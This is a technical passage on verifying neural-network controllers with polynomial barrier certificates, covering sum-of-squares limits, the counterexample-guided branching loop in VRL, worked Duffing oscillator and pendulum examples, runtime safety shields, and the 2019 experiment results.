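The sum-of-squares test can also reject a polynomial that is never negative. A classic example is Motzkin's polynomial,

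$$x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 + 1 - 3x^2y^2.$$

The average of three non-negative numbers is at least the cube root of their product, and applying this to the first three terms shows that the polynomial is never negative. But the polynomial is not a sum of squares, so a solver would fail if a proof depended on showing that it is never negative.

The degree of the multipliers is another limit. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) relies on a theorem by Mihai Putinar, which guarantees that, under a boundedness assumption, suitable multipliers exist for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a region. But their degree can be exponential in the number of variables. A practical search fixes a low degree, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that suitable multipliers exist at that degree.

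None of these failures produces a run that ends in an unsafe state, so they don't show whether VRL should change the program, raise the degree or try a smaller set of start states.

### How the problem grows

Raising the degree requires much more computation. A template with $n$ variables and maximum degree $d$ has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. The last column below gives the number of rows in the Gram matrix for a polynomial of the same degree.

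| State variables | Degree | Coefficients in E | Rows in the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 4,845 | 153 |
| 16 | 8 | 735,471 | 4,845 |

The eight-car platoon in the 2019 experiments has 16 variables. For a degree-8 polynomial in those variables, the symmetric Gram matrix would contain more than 11 million separate entries.

Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that at a fixed degree, the required computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, so they expected their method to scale better than many other methods. Zhu and colleagues used degree 4 for their main results. The template for their largest system, which has 18 variables, has 7,315 coefficients, and VRL still found a certificate for it.

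Nonlinear dynamics give the third condition a higher degree than the certificate template. If the next state contains a cubic term, as in an oscillator with a stiffening spring, a certificate $E$ of degree 4 produces an $E(s')$ of degree 12, so the solver must prove an inequality of degree 12.

### When a disturbance breaks the third condition

Condition 3 is stronger than safety requires. An invariant only has to keep runs from leaving it, but condition 3 also forbids $E$ from rising deep inside the set, where a small rise would do no harm. This restriction becomes a serious problem when outside forces act on the system.

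Zhu and colleagues model such forces by adding a bounded vector $d$ to the rate of change. For the scalar system with $a = -3s$, this gives

$$s' = 0.8s + 0.1d, \qquad |d| \le 2.$$

The program is still safe. If $|s| \le 1$, then $|s'| \le 0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, so the state never leaves the interval from −1 to 1. But at $s = 0$ a disturbance of 2 moves the state to 0.2, which raises $E = s^2 - 1$ from −1 to −0.96, so condition 3 fails.

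No other polynomial works either, whatever its degree. Over several steps, the disturbance can move the state from 0 to any point strictly between −1 and 1, and from any such point back to 0. If $E$ never increases along these paths, it must have the same value at all these points. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so $E$ cannot be non-positive on start states and positive on unsafe ones. A step function equal to 0 for $|s| \le 1$ and to 1 elsewhere would meet all three conditions, but it is not a polynomial.

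Zhu and colleagues report that their verification supports disturbances through condition 3, and they treat road curvature as a disturbance in one of their systems, a lane-keeping car. But read literally, condition 3 excludes even the safe scalar system above.

The repair is to require only what an invariant needs:

$$E(s) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ E(s') \le 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } d.$$

This holds for $E = s^2 - 1$. Prajna and Jadbabaie gave a strong and a weak version in 2004. In continuous time, their weak version restricts $E$ only on the boundary, where $E = 0$, because a continuous run cannot jump over it. As printed, it allows the rate of change of $E$ to be zero there, which is slightly too permissive. If $x$ increases at a constant speed, $E = x^3$ has zero rate of change at $x = 0$ but still passes from negative to positive values. The version Kranzlmüller and colleagues use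 rules out such cases by requiring $E$ to strictly decrease on the boundary.

The weaker condition costs the search its convexity. To apply it only where $E(s) \le 0$, the solver needs another multiplier and must show that

$$\sigma(s,d)\,E(s) - E(s') - \tau(s,d)\,(4 - d^2)$$

is a sum of squares, where $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are sums of squares too. Both $\sigma$ and $E$ are unknown, so their coefficients multiply each other. Ren and Zhao note that problems of this bilinear kind are NP-hard in general.

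Fochesato and colleagues avoid the product by fixing the multiplier in advance as a constant $1 - \beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With the signs used here, their condition is

$$E(s') \le (1-\beta)\,E(s).$$

Deep inside the invariant, where $E$ is very negative, this lets $E$ rise a little. At the boundary it allows no rise above zero. For the scalar system, $\beta = 0.2$ works with $E = s^2 - 1$, because

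$$0.8\,E(s) - E(s') = 0.16\left(s - \tfrac{d}{2}\right)^2 + 0.05\,(4 - d^2),$$

and both terms are non-negative for $|d| \le 2$. But someone has to choose $\beta$. For $s^2 - 1$, the value 0.2 is the only one that works, since the worst disturbance at $s = 1$ returns the state exactly to 1. The roomier $s^2 - 3.9$ tolerates any $\beta$ from about 0.03 to 0.34. Fochesato and colleagues suggest repeating the convex search for different values, which is affordable for a single number. Even then, the condition also restricts states outside the invariant, so it remains stricter than necessary.

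Another way to avoid multiplying unknowns together is to solve for them alternately. Prajna and Jadbabaie first set the multipliers to simple constants and find $E$, then hold $E$ fixed and improve the multipliers, then hold those fixed and improve $E$. They tested this on a system with three variables and a controller that switches on and off, aiming to prove that one variable stays between −5 and 5. The first round verified safety only for disturbances within ±0.005, the second for ±0.625, and the third for the required ±1. The procedure may stop short of the best solution, but here better multipliers made the verified range 200 times wider with a certificate of the same degree.

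Researchers have since relaxed the conditions in other ways. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) cites work on exponential conditions, which are the continuous-time counterpart of a fixed $\beta$, and on certificates made of several functions. A *K-inductive* certificate requires $E$ to stay below its limit at the next step only if it has done so for the previous $K$ steps, so the proof can use more of a run's history.

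All these proofs assume a bound on the disturbance. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating this bound during operation by fitting a normal distribution to the data. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a disturbance that follows one will occasionally exceed any bound taken from it. Fochesato and colleagues note that with unbounded disturbances the state of their linear systems will eventually leave the safe set with probability one. One can then prove at most a probability of staying safe for a limited time. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, had already adapted certificates to give an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

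### Certificate search in 2025 and 2026

Sum-of-squares methods apply directly only to polynomial systems. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives this limit as a reason for replacing the polynomial with a neural network. The network serves as $E$, not as the controller, so it never runs the machine, and one successful check of its conditions is enough to prove the program safe.

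The usual way to find a barrier certificate is a counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) loop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a network on sampled states and then using a constraint solver to test the certificate's conditions over the full model. In tools such as FOSSIL, each counterexample is a state where a condition fails. This is more informative than a failed sum-of-squares search, but it only shows that the certificate is faulty, and the controller may still be safe.

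Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two steps. In each round of training, they compute bounds on the network's output over whole regions of states. Their training error measures how far these bounds are from meeting the conditions, so an error of zero proves that the conditions hold. Their method succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems with up to nine variables. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of attempts, while a sum-of-squares tool always succeeded but took 67.8 seconds. On a polynomial system with two variables, the sum-of-squares tool was faster, taking 0.3 seconds compared with 1.4 for their method. The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. With other settings, the success rate on one system with three variables ranged from 0% to 80%.

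Ren and Zhao trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a description of a system and propose a polynomial $E$ as a certificate. A sum-of-squares solver then checks the proposal. Since $E$ is known, the check has no product of unknowns and is therefore convex, even for the weaker condition. Ren and Zhao compared this method with FOSSIL and with PENBMI, a solver that works on the bilinear problem directly. The table shows how often each found a valid certificate.

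| State variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |

Ren and Zhao built these 1,000 test systems by choosing a certificate first and then constructing dynamics to fit it. Every system in the table is therefore safe, and any failure means the method did not find a certificate that exists. With five variables, even the best method failed on half of the systems. The comparison probably favors the language model, which trained on 100,000 systems built the same way.

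Much larger systems can be certified if they are monotone, meaning that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any part of the next state. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove that if the unsafe states of a monotone system are those above some threshold, the system is safe exactly when it has a certificate that is also monotone. They can verify such a certificate by checking only the corners of finitely many boxes of states, and they certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables in about 13 minutes.

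The inverted pendulum does not fit this description. It can fall to either side, so its unsafe states do not all lie above a threshold. Also, the further it leans to the right, the harder its controller must push to the left, which lowers the next angular velocity. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be part of a larger monotone system, but their guarantee of a monotone certificate would then apply to the larger system.

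## Adding branches from counterexamples until every start state is covered

When VRL finds no barrier certificate for a program, it tries again with a smaller set of start states. Each program it proves safe becomes one branch of the final program. This procedure, Algorithm 2 in Zhu et al., returns a list of programs, each paired with the invariant that proves it safe.

### The loop, step by step

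Algorithm 2 takes the network, the sketch and the transition system, and begins with an empty list:

1. Check whether the invariants on the list together contain every start state. If they do, stop and return the list.
2. Otherwise, pick a start state $s_0$ that lies outside all of them. This is the counterexample.
3. Set a radius $r$ to the diameter of the set of start states.
4. Form a region from the start states whose every coordinate is within $r$ of the same coordinate of $s_0$.
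5. Fit a program to the network using runs that begin in this region, then search for an invariant that contains the region.
6. If the search fails, halve $r$ and go back to step 4.
7. If it succeeds, add the program and its invariant to the list and go back to step 1.

Zhu and colleagues use the solver Z3 for the check in step 1. If the list holds the invariants $E_1 \le 0, \dots, E_k \le 0$, the solver has to determine whether some start state satisfies

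$$E_1(s) > 0,\quad E_2(s) > 0,\quad \dots,\quad E_k(s) > 0.$$

Any start state that no existing branch covers can serve as the next counterexample. Checking whether one exists involves polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, which an algorithm can in principle always decide. If the check shows that there is no such state, coverage is proved.

Shrinking the region changes the set of start states but not the unsafe states or the dynamics, so only the certificate's condition on start states gets easier to meet. It also changes the program, because the random search scores only runs that begin in the smaller region. A linear rule may work for some start states even if it cannot work for all of them.

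An invariant often extends well beyond the region that VRL used to find it. Because the program stays safe when started from any state in its invariant, VRL counts every start state inside the invariant as covered, including those outside the region. A few small regions may therefore be enough to cover all the start states.

VRL resets the radius to its full value for each new counterexample, so it always first tries to cover all the start states with one new program. If the attempts keep failing even on a tiny region, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network may be unsafe from $s_0$ or that the sketch may not be expressive enough. Algorithm 2 does not determine which, and it may keep halving the radius forever.

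### What counts as a counterexample

In classical CEGIS, a counterexample is an input on which the candidate program fails. As Solar-Lezama explains in *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), the counterexample also rules out every other program that fails on that input.

Some programs' failures can't be reproduced from an input alone. In 2008, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík synthesized queues and other data structures that several threads use at once, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*. Such programs can fail because of the order in which the threads take their steps. Their verifier therefore returned a trace, a record of one complete failing run, and the synthesizer used it to discard other candidates. For one queue, the system found a correct program among more than 100 million candidates in about 50 minutes.

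VRL's counterexamples come from the coverage check in step 1, not from the verifier, which returns neither an input nor a trace. Each is only a start state that still lacks a proof, and nobody has run a program from it and seen it fail. The first is a random start state, because the list is still empty at that point.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, distinguish two kinds of query that a synthesizer can make about a candidate program. A correctness query always determines whether the program is correct, and returns a counterexample if it isn't. A counterexample query is weaker because it may return nothing even when the program is wrong, though any counterexample it does return is genuine. VRL's search for an invariant has the opposite weakness, because finding one proves the program correct but the search may fail even when the program is correct.

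In classical CEGIS, each counterexample shrinks the set of candidate programs, and the new candidate replaces the old one. VRL instead adds a program for each counterexample and keeps using the old one for the states where its proof holds. Shi and colleagues also treat uncovered start states as counterexamples in Aegis, but use them to adjust a single linear rule.

The version of CEGIS that the University of Washington teaches also ends the loop if the synthesizer finds no program that works on the collected inputs, which means that the sketch cannot express a solution. VRL has no equivalent stopping point.

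### Two branches for the Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its state consists of a position $x$ and a velocity $y$, and the controller's action is a push $a$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot x &= y,\\
\dot y &= -0.6y - x - x^3 + a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The term $-0.6y$ is friction, and $-x - x^3$ is the pull of the spring. A run may start anywhere with $-2.5 \le x \le 2.5$ and $-2 \le y \le 2$. A state is unsafe if either variable is below −5 or above 5. The sketch is $\theta_1x + \theta_2y$, and the certificates have degree 4.

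VRL first samples the start state $(-0.46, -0.36)$. The start states form a rectangle 5 wide and 4 high, so if the diameter is the distance between opposite corners, $r$ starts at about 6.4. Halving it once gives 3.2, which still takes in the whole rectangle. Only at 1.6 does the region become smaller, with $x$ between −2.06 and 1.14 and $y$ between −1.96 and 1.24. Zhu and colleagues do not report the radius at which the proof succeeded, but it did so for only part of the rectangle. The resulting program is

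$$P_1(x,y) = 0.39x - 1.41y.$$

The velocity term acts as extra friction. The position term pushes away from the centre, which is harmless because the spring pulls back more strongly. The invariant for $P_1$, called $\varphi_1$, is the set of states where $E_1 \le 0$, with

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_1 ={}& (0.4x + 1.6)\,y^3 + (1.4x^2 + 11.3x + 53.7)\,y^2\\
&+ (2.9x^3 + 20.1x^2 + 39.2x)\,y\\
&+ 20.9x^4 + 29.6x^3 + 25.2x^2 - 680.
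\end{aligned}
$$

VRL then finds that the start state $(2.249, 2)$ is not covered. There, $E_1$ is about 1,129, far above zero. VRL uses this state as its next counterexample and obtains a program with stronger damping:

$$P_2(x,y) = 0.88x - 2.34y.$$

Its invariant, $\varphi_2$, is the set where $E_2 \le 0$, with

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_2 ={}& -0.3y^3 + (40.4 - 1.5x - 0.2x^2)\,y^2 + (0.9x^3 + 4.7x)\,y\\
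&+ 12.8x^4 - 5.9x^3 + 2.2x^2 - 619.
\end{aligned}
$$

The new invariant contains the counterexample, because $E_2$ is about −164 there. The table gives both values at this point and at the corners of the rectangle of start states.

| Start state $(x,y)$ | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Program that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2.249, 2)$ | 1,129.3 | −164.2 | $P_2$ |
| $(-2.5, -2)$ | −1.2 | 212.6 | $P_1$ |
| $(-2.5, 2)$ | −62.4 | 104.5 | $P_1$ |
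| $(2.5, -2)$ | 560.5 | −105.1 | $P_2$ |
| $(2.5, 2)$ | 1,677.9 | −6.6 | $P_2$ |

Neither invariant covers the rectangle alone. $\varphi_1$ contains only the two left corners and $\varphi_2$ only the two right ones. At two corners the margin is so thin that rounding in the printed coefficients could change the sign, so confirming those corners would require the full coefficients. Z3 reported that the two invariants together cover every start state, and the loop stopped with this program:

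$$
P(x,y) =
\begin{cases}
0.39x - 1.41y & \text{if } E_1(x,y) \le 0,\\
0.88x - 2.34y & \text{otherwise, if } E_2(x,y) \le 0,\\
\text{abort} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

### The counterexample was not a failure

$P_1$ is in fact safe from $(2.249, 2)$, although VRL had not proved it. With $P_1$ in control, the velocity changes at the rate

$$\dot y = -2.01y - 0.61x - x^3.$$

Consider the quantity

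$$V = \tfrac12y^2 + 0.305x^2 + \tfrac14x^4,$$

which is the energy of the controlled oscillator. Differentiating it along a run gives $\dot V = -2.01y^2$, so $V$ never increases. At the counterexample, $V$ is about 9.9. To reach $y = 5$ or $y = -5$, the system would need a $V$ of at least 12.5, and to reach $x = 5$ or $x = -5$ it would need about 164. A run of $P_1$ from the counterexample therefore never becomes unsafe.

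A slightly longer argument covers all the other start states. $V$ is largest at the corners of the rectangle, where it is about 13.7. If a run reached $y = -5$, the energy left for the position terms would keep $|x|$ below 1.3. But then $\dot y$ would exceed 7, so the velocity would be rising and could not have just fallen to −5. The same reasoning rules out $y = 5$. The argument treats time as continuous, but its margin is large compared with the error from 0.01-second steps.

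$P_1$ enforces safety from every start state on its own, although Zhu and colleagues write that neither program does. Their claim is true only of the invariants, neither of which covers every start state, so the second branch was needed only to complete the proof. It doesn't show that the system needs a different action there, as someone reading the finished program might reasonably assume.

### Why the combined program is safe

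Switching between controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe, because one could carry the system to a state from which the other fails. Zhu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that the programs from Algorithm 2 can be combined safely. They say this holds by construction, and the proof is short.

Suppose the algorithm returns the pairs $(P_1, \varphi_1), \dots, (P_n, \varphi_n)$. The combined program $P$ tests the invariants in order and runs the program that belongs to the first one containing the current state. The theorem states that the union

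$$\varphi = \varphi_1 \cup \varphi_2 \cup \dots \cup \varphi_n$$

is an inductive invariant of $P$. This requires three checks:

- *Start states.* The loop ends only when every start state is in at least one $\varphi_i$, so $\varphi$ contains them all.
- *Unsafe states.* No $\varphi_i$ contains an unsafe state, so their union doesn't either.
- *Steps.* Take any state $s$ in $\varphi$, and let $\varphi_i$ be the first invariant on the list that contains it. $P$ then runs $P_i$. Since $P_i$ never leaves $\varphi_i$, the next state is also in $\varphi_i$, and therefore in $\varphi$.

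By induction, a run of $P$ from any start state stays in $\varphi$ and never reaches an unsafe state. It also never gets to the final "abort", which runs only outside $\varphi$.

The proof works because $P$ runs each program only inside that program's own invariant. If $P$ chose between $P_1$ and $P_2$ by some other rule, such as the sign of $x$, the third check could fail because $P_1$ might run at a state that only $\varphi_2$ contains, where nothing has been proved about $P_1$.

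The order of the tests affects only which action the system takes where invariants overlap. It does not affect safety, because if a state is in both $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, either program keeps the system inside an invariant.

The proof also limits how often $P$ can switch. If $P_i$ is in control, the next state is in $\varphi_i$, so the first invariant that contains it is either $\varphi_i$ or one earlier on the list. During a run, $P$ can therefore only switch to an earlier branch. A program with $n$ branches switches at most $n-1$ times and never returns to a branch it has left. In the Duffing example, a run that begins under $P_2$ may switch to $P_1$ but then stays there. This limit applies when $P$ runs alone, because a neural policy could move the system between invariants in any order.

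The theorem also explains why extra branches help VRL. A single certificate of degree 4 can describe only certain shapes, and every such shape that contains the reachable states may also contain an unsafe state. The union of several such shapes can be one that no single polynomial of that degree describes, so VRL can prove more while keeping each search at a degree the solver can manage.

### Three branches for a stricter pendulum

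The same loop produced the three-branch program for the pendulum with the 23° limit, whose runs still start at up to 20° and 20° per second in either direction:

$$
P(\eta,\omega) =
\begin{cases}
-17.28\,\eta - 10.09\,\omega & \text{if } E_1 \le 0,\\
-17.34\,\eta - 10.74\,\omega & \text{otherwise, if } E_2 \le 0,\\
-25.79\,\eta - 16.25\,\omega & \text{otherwise, if } E_3 \le 0,\\
\text{abort} & \text{otherwise,}
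\end{cases}
$$

with these certificates for its three rules $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_1 ={}& 8579\omega^4 - (5472\eta + 120)\,\omega^3 + (3831\eta^2 + 3947\eta + 1104)\,\omega^2\\
&+ (13732\eta^3 + 9634\eta^2 + 1915\eta)\,\omega\\
&+ 17533\eta^4 + 6813\eta^3 + 1928\eta^2 - 313,\\[4pt]
E_2 ={}& 2579\omega^4 + (581\eta - 189)\,\omega^3 + (287 + 243\eta - 351\eta^2)\,\omega^2\\
&+ (826\eta^3 + 9\eta^2 + 170\eta)\,\omega\\
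&+ 2485\eta^4 + 591\eta^3 + 484\eta^2 - 82,\\[4pt]
E_3 ={}& 7661\omega^4 + (21365\eta - 8742)\,\omega^3 + (85376\eta^2 - 66684\eta + 12503)\,\omega^2\\
&+ (64763\eta^3 - 54416\eta^2 + 11736\eta)\,\omega\\
&+ 115496\eta^4 - 111271\eta^3 + 33701\eta^2 - 1185.
\end{aligned}
$$

The numbers make sense if angles are in radians, so that 20° is about 0.349. The most demanding start states are the four corners, where both the angle and the angular velocity are at their limits:

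| Pendulum at the start | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $E_3$ | Rule that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left, swings left | −5.3 | 95.7 | 20,505 | $P_1$ |
| Leans left, swings right | 92.0 | −2.8 | 9,715 | $P_2$ |
| Leans right, swings left | 198.0 | 83.4 | −50.5 | $P_3$ |
| Leans right, swings right | 1,719 | 151.3 | −5.6 | $P_3$ |

Each corner lies in exactly one invariant, and each invariant contains at least one corner, so removing any branch would leave some start states without a proof.

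An upright pendulum at rest is inside all three invariants, so $P_1$ controls it. If the pendulum starts at rest but leaning to the right, $P_1$ acts up to about 14.6°, $P_2$ from there to about 17.4°, and $P_3$ beyond that. $P_3$ is the strongest rule, so the loop has in effect given the pendulum a firmer rule for large leans to the right than near the centre. When the pendulum is at 20° and swinging further right at full speed, $P_3$ pushes left with 14.7, while $P_1$ would push with only 9.6.

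$P_1$ and $P_2$, on the other hand, are almost the same rule. Their weights on the angle differ by less than 1%, and their weights on the angular velocity by about 6%. $P_2$ mainly adds an invariant of a different shape, which contains the corner where the pendulum leans left and swings right.

VRL did not prove any single linear rule safe from all the start states, but the third branch gives reason to doubt Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that one may be impossible to find. An ideal pendulum behaves the same way on both sides, and $P_3$ has no constant term, so $P_3$ should also be safe on the mirror image of its invariant, where $E_3(-\eta,-\omega) \le 0$. By the same argument as in the theorem, the invariant and its mirror image together form a larger invariant for $P_3$ alone.

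This larger invariant contains all four corners. The start states it misses are close to upright and moving at nearly 20° per second, where $P_3$ pushes strongly against the motion. $P_3$ may therefore be safe from every start state, but these polynomials do not prove it. As with the Duffing oscillator, needing several branches is stronger evidence of limits in the proof method than of limits in linear control.

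## Running the program as a shield, and what the 2019 experiments measured

When the counterexample loop ends, VRL has a program $P$ and an invariant $\varphi$ that $P$ never leaves. Neither of them restricts the network, so VRL also needs a rule that decides, at every time step, whose action reaches the machine. Zhu and colleagues use the following one, in which $s$ is the current state and $\pi(s)$ is the network's action:

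1. Use the transition system to predict the state $s'$ that $\pi(s)$ would lead to.
2. If $s'$ is in $\varphi$, apply $\pi(s)$.
3. Otherwise, apply $P(s)$.

If the program has several branches, $\varphi$ is the union of their invariants, so $s'$ passes if at least one certificate is non-positive at $s'$. If $s'$ fails, the shield runs the first branch whose invariant contains the current state $s$.

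Looking only one step ahead is enough because VRL's proof of the invariant already covers the later steps. The shield is short. The one Shi and colleagues print for a quadcopter is about six lines long, and its longest line tests a polynomial of degree 4.

Control engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance primary controller that may not be fully verified, a monitor that checks for imminent violations, a backup controller whose output is guaranteed safe, and a switch. The primary controller can be complex software, a neural network or a human pilot. In VRL, the network is the primary controller, the program is the backup, and the invariant test is the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup only has to maintain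 or restore safety by simple, verified means. Some Simplex designs calculate the machine's possible future states while it is running, within the computing time available. VRL does this work in advance, and its contribution is constructing both the backup and the monitor automatically.

A shield could also correct the network's action less drastically, by applying the nearest safe action (*action projection*) or letting the network choose only among safe actions (*action masking*). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared these options with *action replacement*, the category VRL belongs to, on a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Replacement earned more reward on average and relied significantly less on the safety mechanism. The comparison with masking is loose, though, because the study measured masking by the size of the remaining set of safe actions, not by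 how often an action changed. The policies also trained with the safety mechanism on, and replacement and projection worked best when training penalized a policy for actions that the mechanism had to change. VRL shields a network that has already finished training, so the network has had no chance to adapt to the shield.

### Why the combined system stays safe

If the model is exact and the run begins in a start state, the shielded network never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction on the time step.

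The initial state $s_0$ is in $\varphi$, because $\varphi$ contains every start state. Now suppose that $s_k$ is in $\varphi$. There are two cases:

- *The shield applies the network's action.* It does so only after predicting the next state and finding it in $\varphi$. Since the model is exact, the machine moves to the predicted state, so $s_{k+1}$ is in $\varphi$.
- *The shield applies $P(s_k)$.* The program never leaves $\varphi$ from a state inside it, so $s_{k+1}$ is again in $\varphi$.

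Every state of the run is therefore in $\varphi$, which contains no unsafe state.

The proof uses no fact about the network, so a random number generator in its place would be just as safe, though useless as a controller. The proof does depend on where the run begins. Outside $\varphi$, the program has no proved action and goes to its "abort" line, so if an operator switches the shield on partway through a run, the guarantee holds only if the machine is inside $\varphi$ at that moment. The guarantee also relies on the model, and an error in the model can invalidate it.

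If outside disturbances can affect the system, the shield must check that the next state $s'$ stays in the invariant $\varphi$ for every disturbance the model allows. The rule as printed checks only one predicted state, which isn't enough to keep the guarantee. For example, suppose the scalar system with a disturbance is $s' = s + 0.1(s + a + d)$ with $|d| \le 2$, and the invariant is $|s| \le 1$. If the state is 0.9 and the network returns $a = 0$, the predicted state without a disturbance is 0.99, which passes. But a disturbance of 2 would make the next state 1.19, which is outside the invariant.

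### The same action under two invariants

Without disturbances, the scalar system is $s' = s + 0.1(s + a)$, the program is $a = -3s$, and a state is unsafe if $|s| \ge 2$. Two valid certificates for this program are $E = s^2 - 1$ and $E = s^2 - 3.9$. Suppose that the state is 0.9 and the network returns the action 4. The predicted state is

$$s' = 0.9 + 0.1\,(0.9 + 4) = 1.39.$$

With the certificate $E = s^2 - 1$, the value at 1.39 is about 0.93, which is positive, so the shield blocks the network's action and applies the program's action, −2.7, which moves the state to 0.72. If only the certificate changes, to $E = s^2 - 3.9$, the value is about −1.97 and the shield allows the network's action.

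The difference remains even if the network is badly broken and returns 4 at every step. The table shows the state after each step and which controller acted.

| Step | With $E = s^2 - 1$ | With $E = s^2 - 3.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 (program) | 1.39 (network) |
| 2 | 0.58 (program) | 1.93 (network) |
| 3 | 0.46 (program) | 1.54 (program) |
| 4 | 0.91 (network) | 1.23 (program) |
| 5 | 0.73 (program) | 1.76 (network) |
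| 6 | 0.58 (program) | 1.41 (program) |

Over ten steps, the shield with the narrow invariant intervenes eight times and the one with the wide invariant intervenes five times. Both keep the system safe, but the wide one lets the state come within about 0.05 of the unsafe region. Neither run settles, because the shielded network keeps pushing the state back towards the edge of the invariant. The program alone would have brought the state down to about 0.1 after ten steps. A shield only guarantees that the machine avoids unsafe states, so the machine may still do nothing useful in the safe ones.

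The most permissive shield would allow every action that leads to a state from which some controller could still keep the system safe. For the scalar system, those are the states with $|s| < 2$, so the wide invariant is close to the best available. Hamilton–Jacobi methods try to compute this largest safe set, while VRL only needs a set that it can prove safe under one particular program. Zhu and colleagues argue that this lets VRL handle larger systems, because it concentrates on the states that the trained controller tries to visit.

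Recent theory gives a reason to want the larger set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a shield can still converge to the best safe policy, even without information about the shield, if the shield prevents every violation and is otherwise as unrestrictive as possible. VRL doesn't meet these conditions, since its invariant may be much smaller than the largest safe set and its network trains before the shield exists. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much its shields interfere with the network.

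### Fifteen simulated systems

Zhu and colleagues tested VRL on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 to 300 neurons each. The largest, which controlled platoons of cars, had three layers and about 330,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each network took 15 to 20 minutes to train on a desktop computer, and each shield took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes to build. Each system then ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, or five million steps per system.

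Seven of the networks never failed. They controlled a satellite, a DC motor, a tape drive, a magnetic pointer, a suspension, a simplified model of blood sugar in diabetic patients, and the cooling of three server racks that heat one another. These systems can't show that a shield corrects mistakes, because there were none to correct. They provide some evidence of permissiveness, since the seven shields never intervened in 35 million steps. The shields still added 2% to 9% to the running time, because they have to test every action even if they never change one.

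The other eight networks all failed at least some of the time. Their safety conditions were more demanding. In CartPole, a cart balancing a pole had to keep the pole within 30° of upright and stay within 0.3 metres of its starting point. The self-driving car had to avoid canals on both sides of the road, and the cars in each platoon had to keep a safe distance from one another. The oscillator was an artificial test with 18 variables, 16 of them in a signal-smoothing filter, and its output had to stay below a threshold.

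| System | Variables | Branches | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
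| Oscillator | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

Zhu and colleagues report that none of these failures occurred with the shields running. The proof implies this if the simulator uses the same equations as the model, so the result mainly confirms that the software does what the theory requires. The intervention counts are more informative because no theorem determines how large they should be.

For most of these systems, the shield rarely changed the network's actions. The pendulum's shield changed 65 actions out of five million, or about one in 77,000. CartPole's changed about one in 2,800, and even the oscillator's changed fewer than 2%.

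The oscillator also had by far the highest overhead, at 21.31%. The invariant test is a more likely cause than the large number of interventions, which is the explanation Zhu and colleagues give. The shield intervened at 1.9% of the steps, so if interventions caused all the overhead, each one would have taken as long as 11 ordinary steps. But an intervention only requires evaluating a linear formula with 18 variables. The invariant test requires evaluating a degree-4 polynomial in 18 variables, which can have 7,315 terms, and the shield runs this test at every step, whether or not it then intervenes. The 8-car platoon's polynomial can be almost as long, but its network is about six times larger, so the same extra work adds a smaller percentage.

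### What the network adds

If the program is safe, an engineer could remove the network, but all 15 systems took longer to reach a steady state with the program alone. The table gives the average number of steps for nine of them.

| System | Shielded network | Program alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| Blood sugar | 2,464 | 2,599 | 1.1 |
| Pendulum | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.3 |
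| 8-car platoon | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1.4 |
| Oscillator | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.6 |
| Lane keeping | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.7 |
| Server cooling | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| CartPole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.8 |
| Self-driving car | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.5 |

The gap between the program alone and the shielded network varied a lot. CartPole needed about 19 seconds under the program and 7 under the shielded network, which is a good reason to keep the network. The DC motor was only 0.3 steps, or 3 milliseconds, slower under the program. For such a machine, an engineer might well prefer the program alone, which is easier to read and needs neither a neural network nor a shield.

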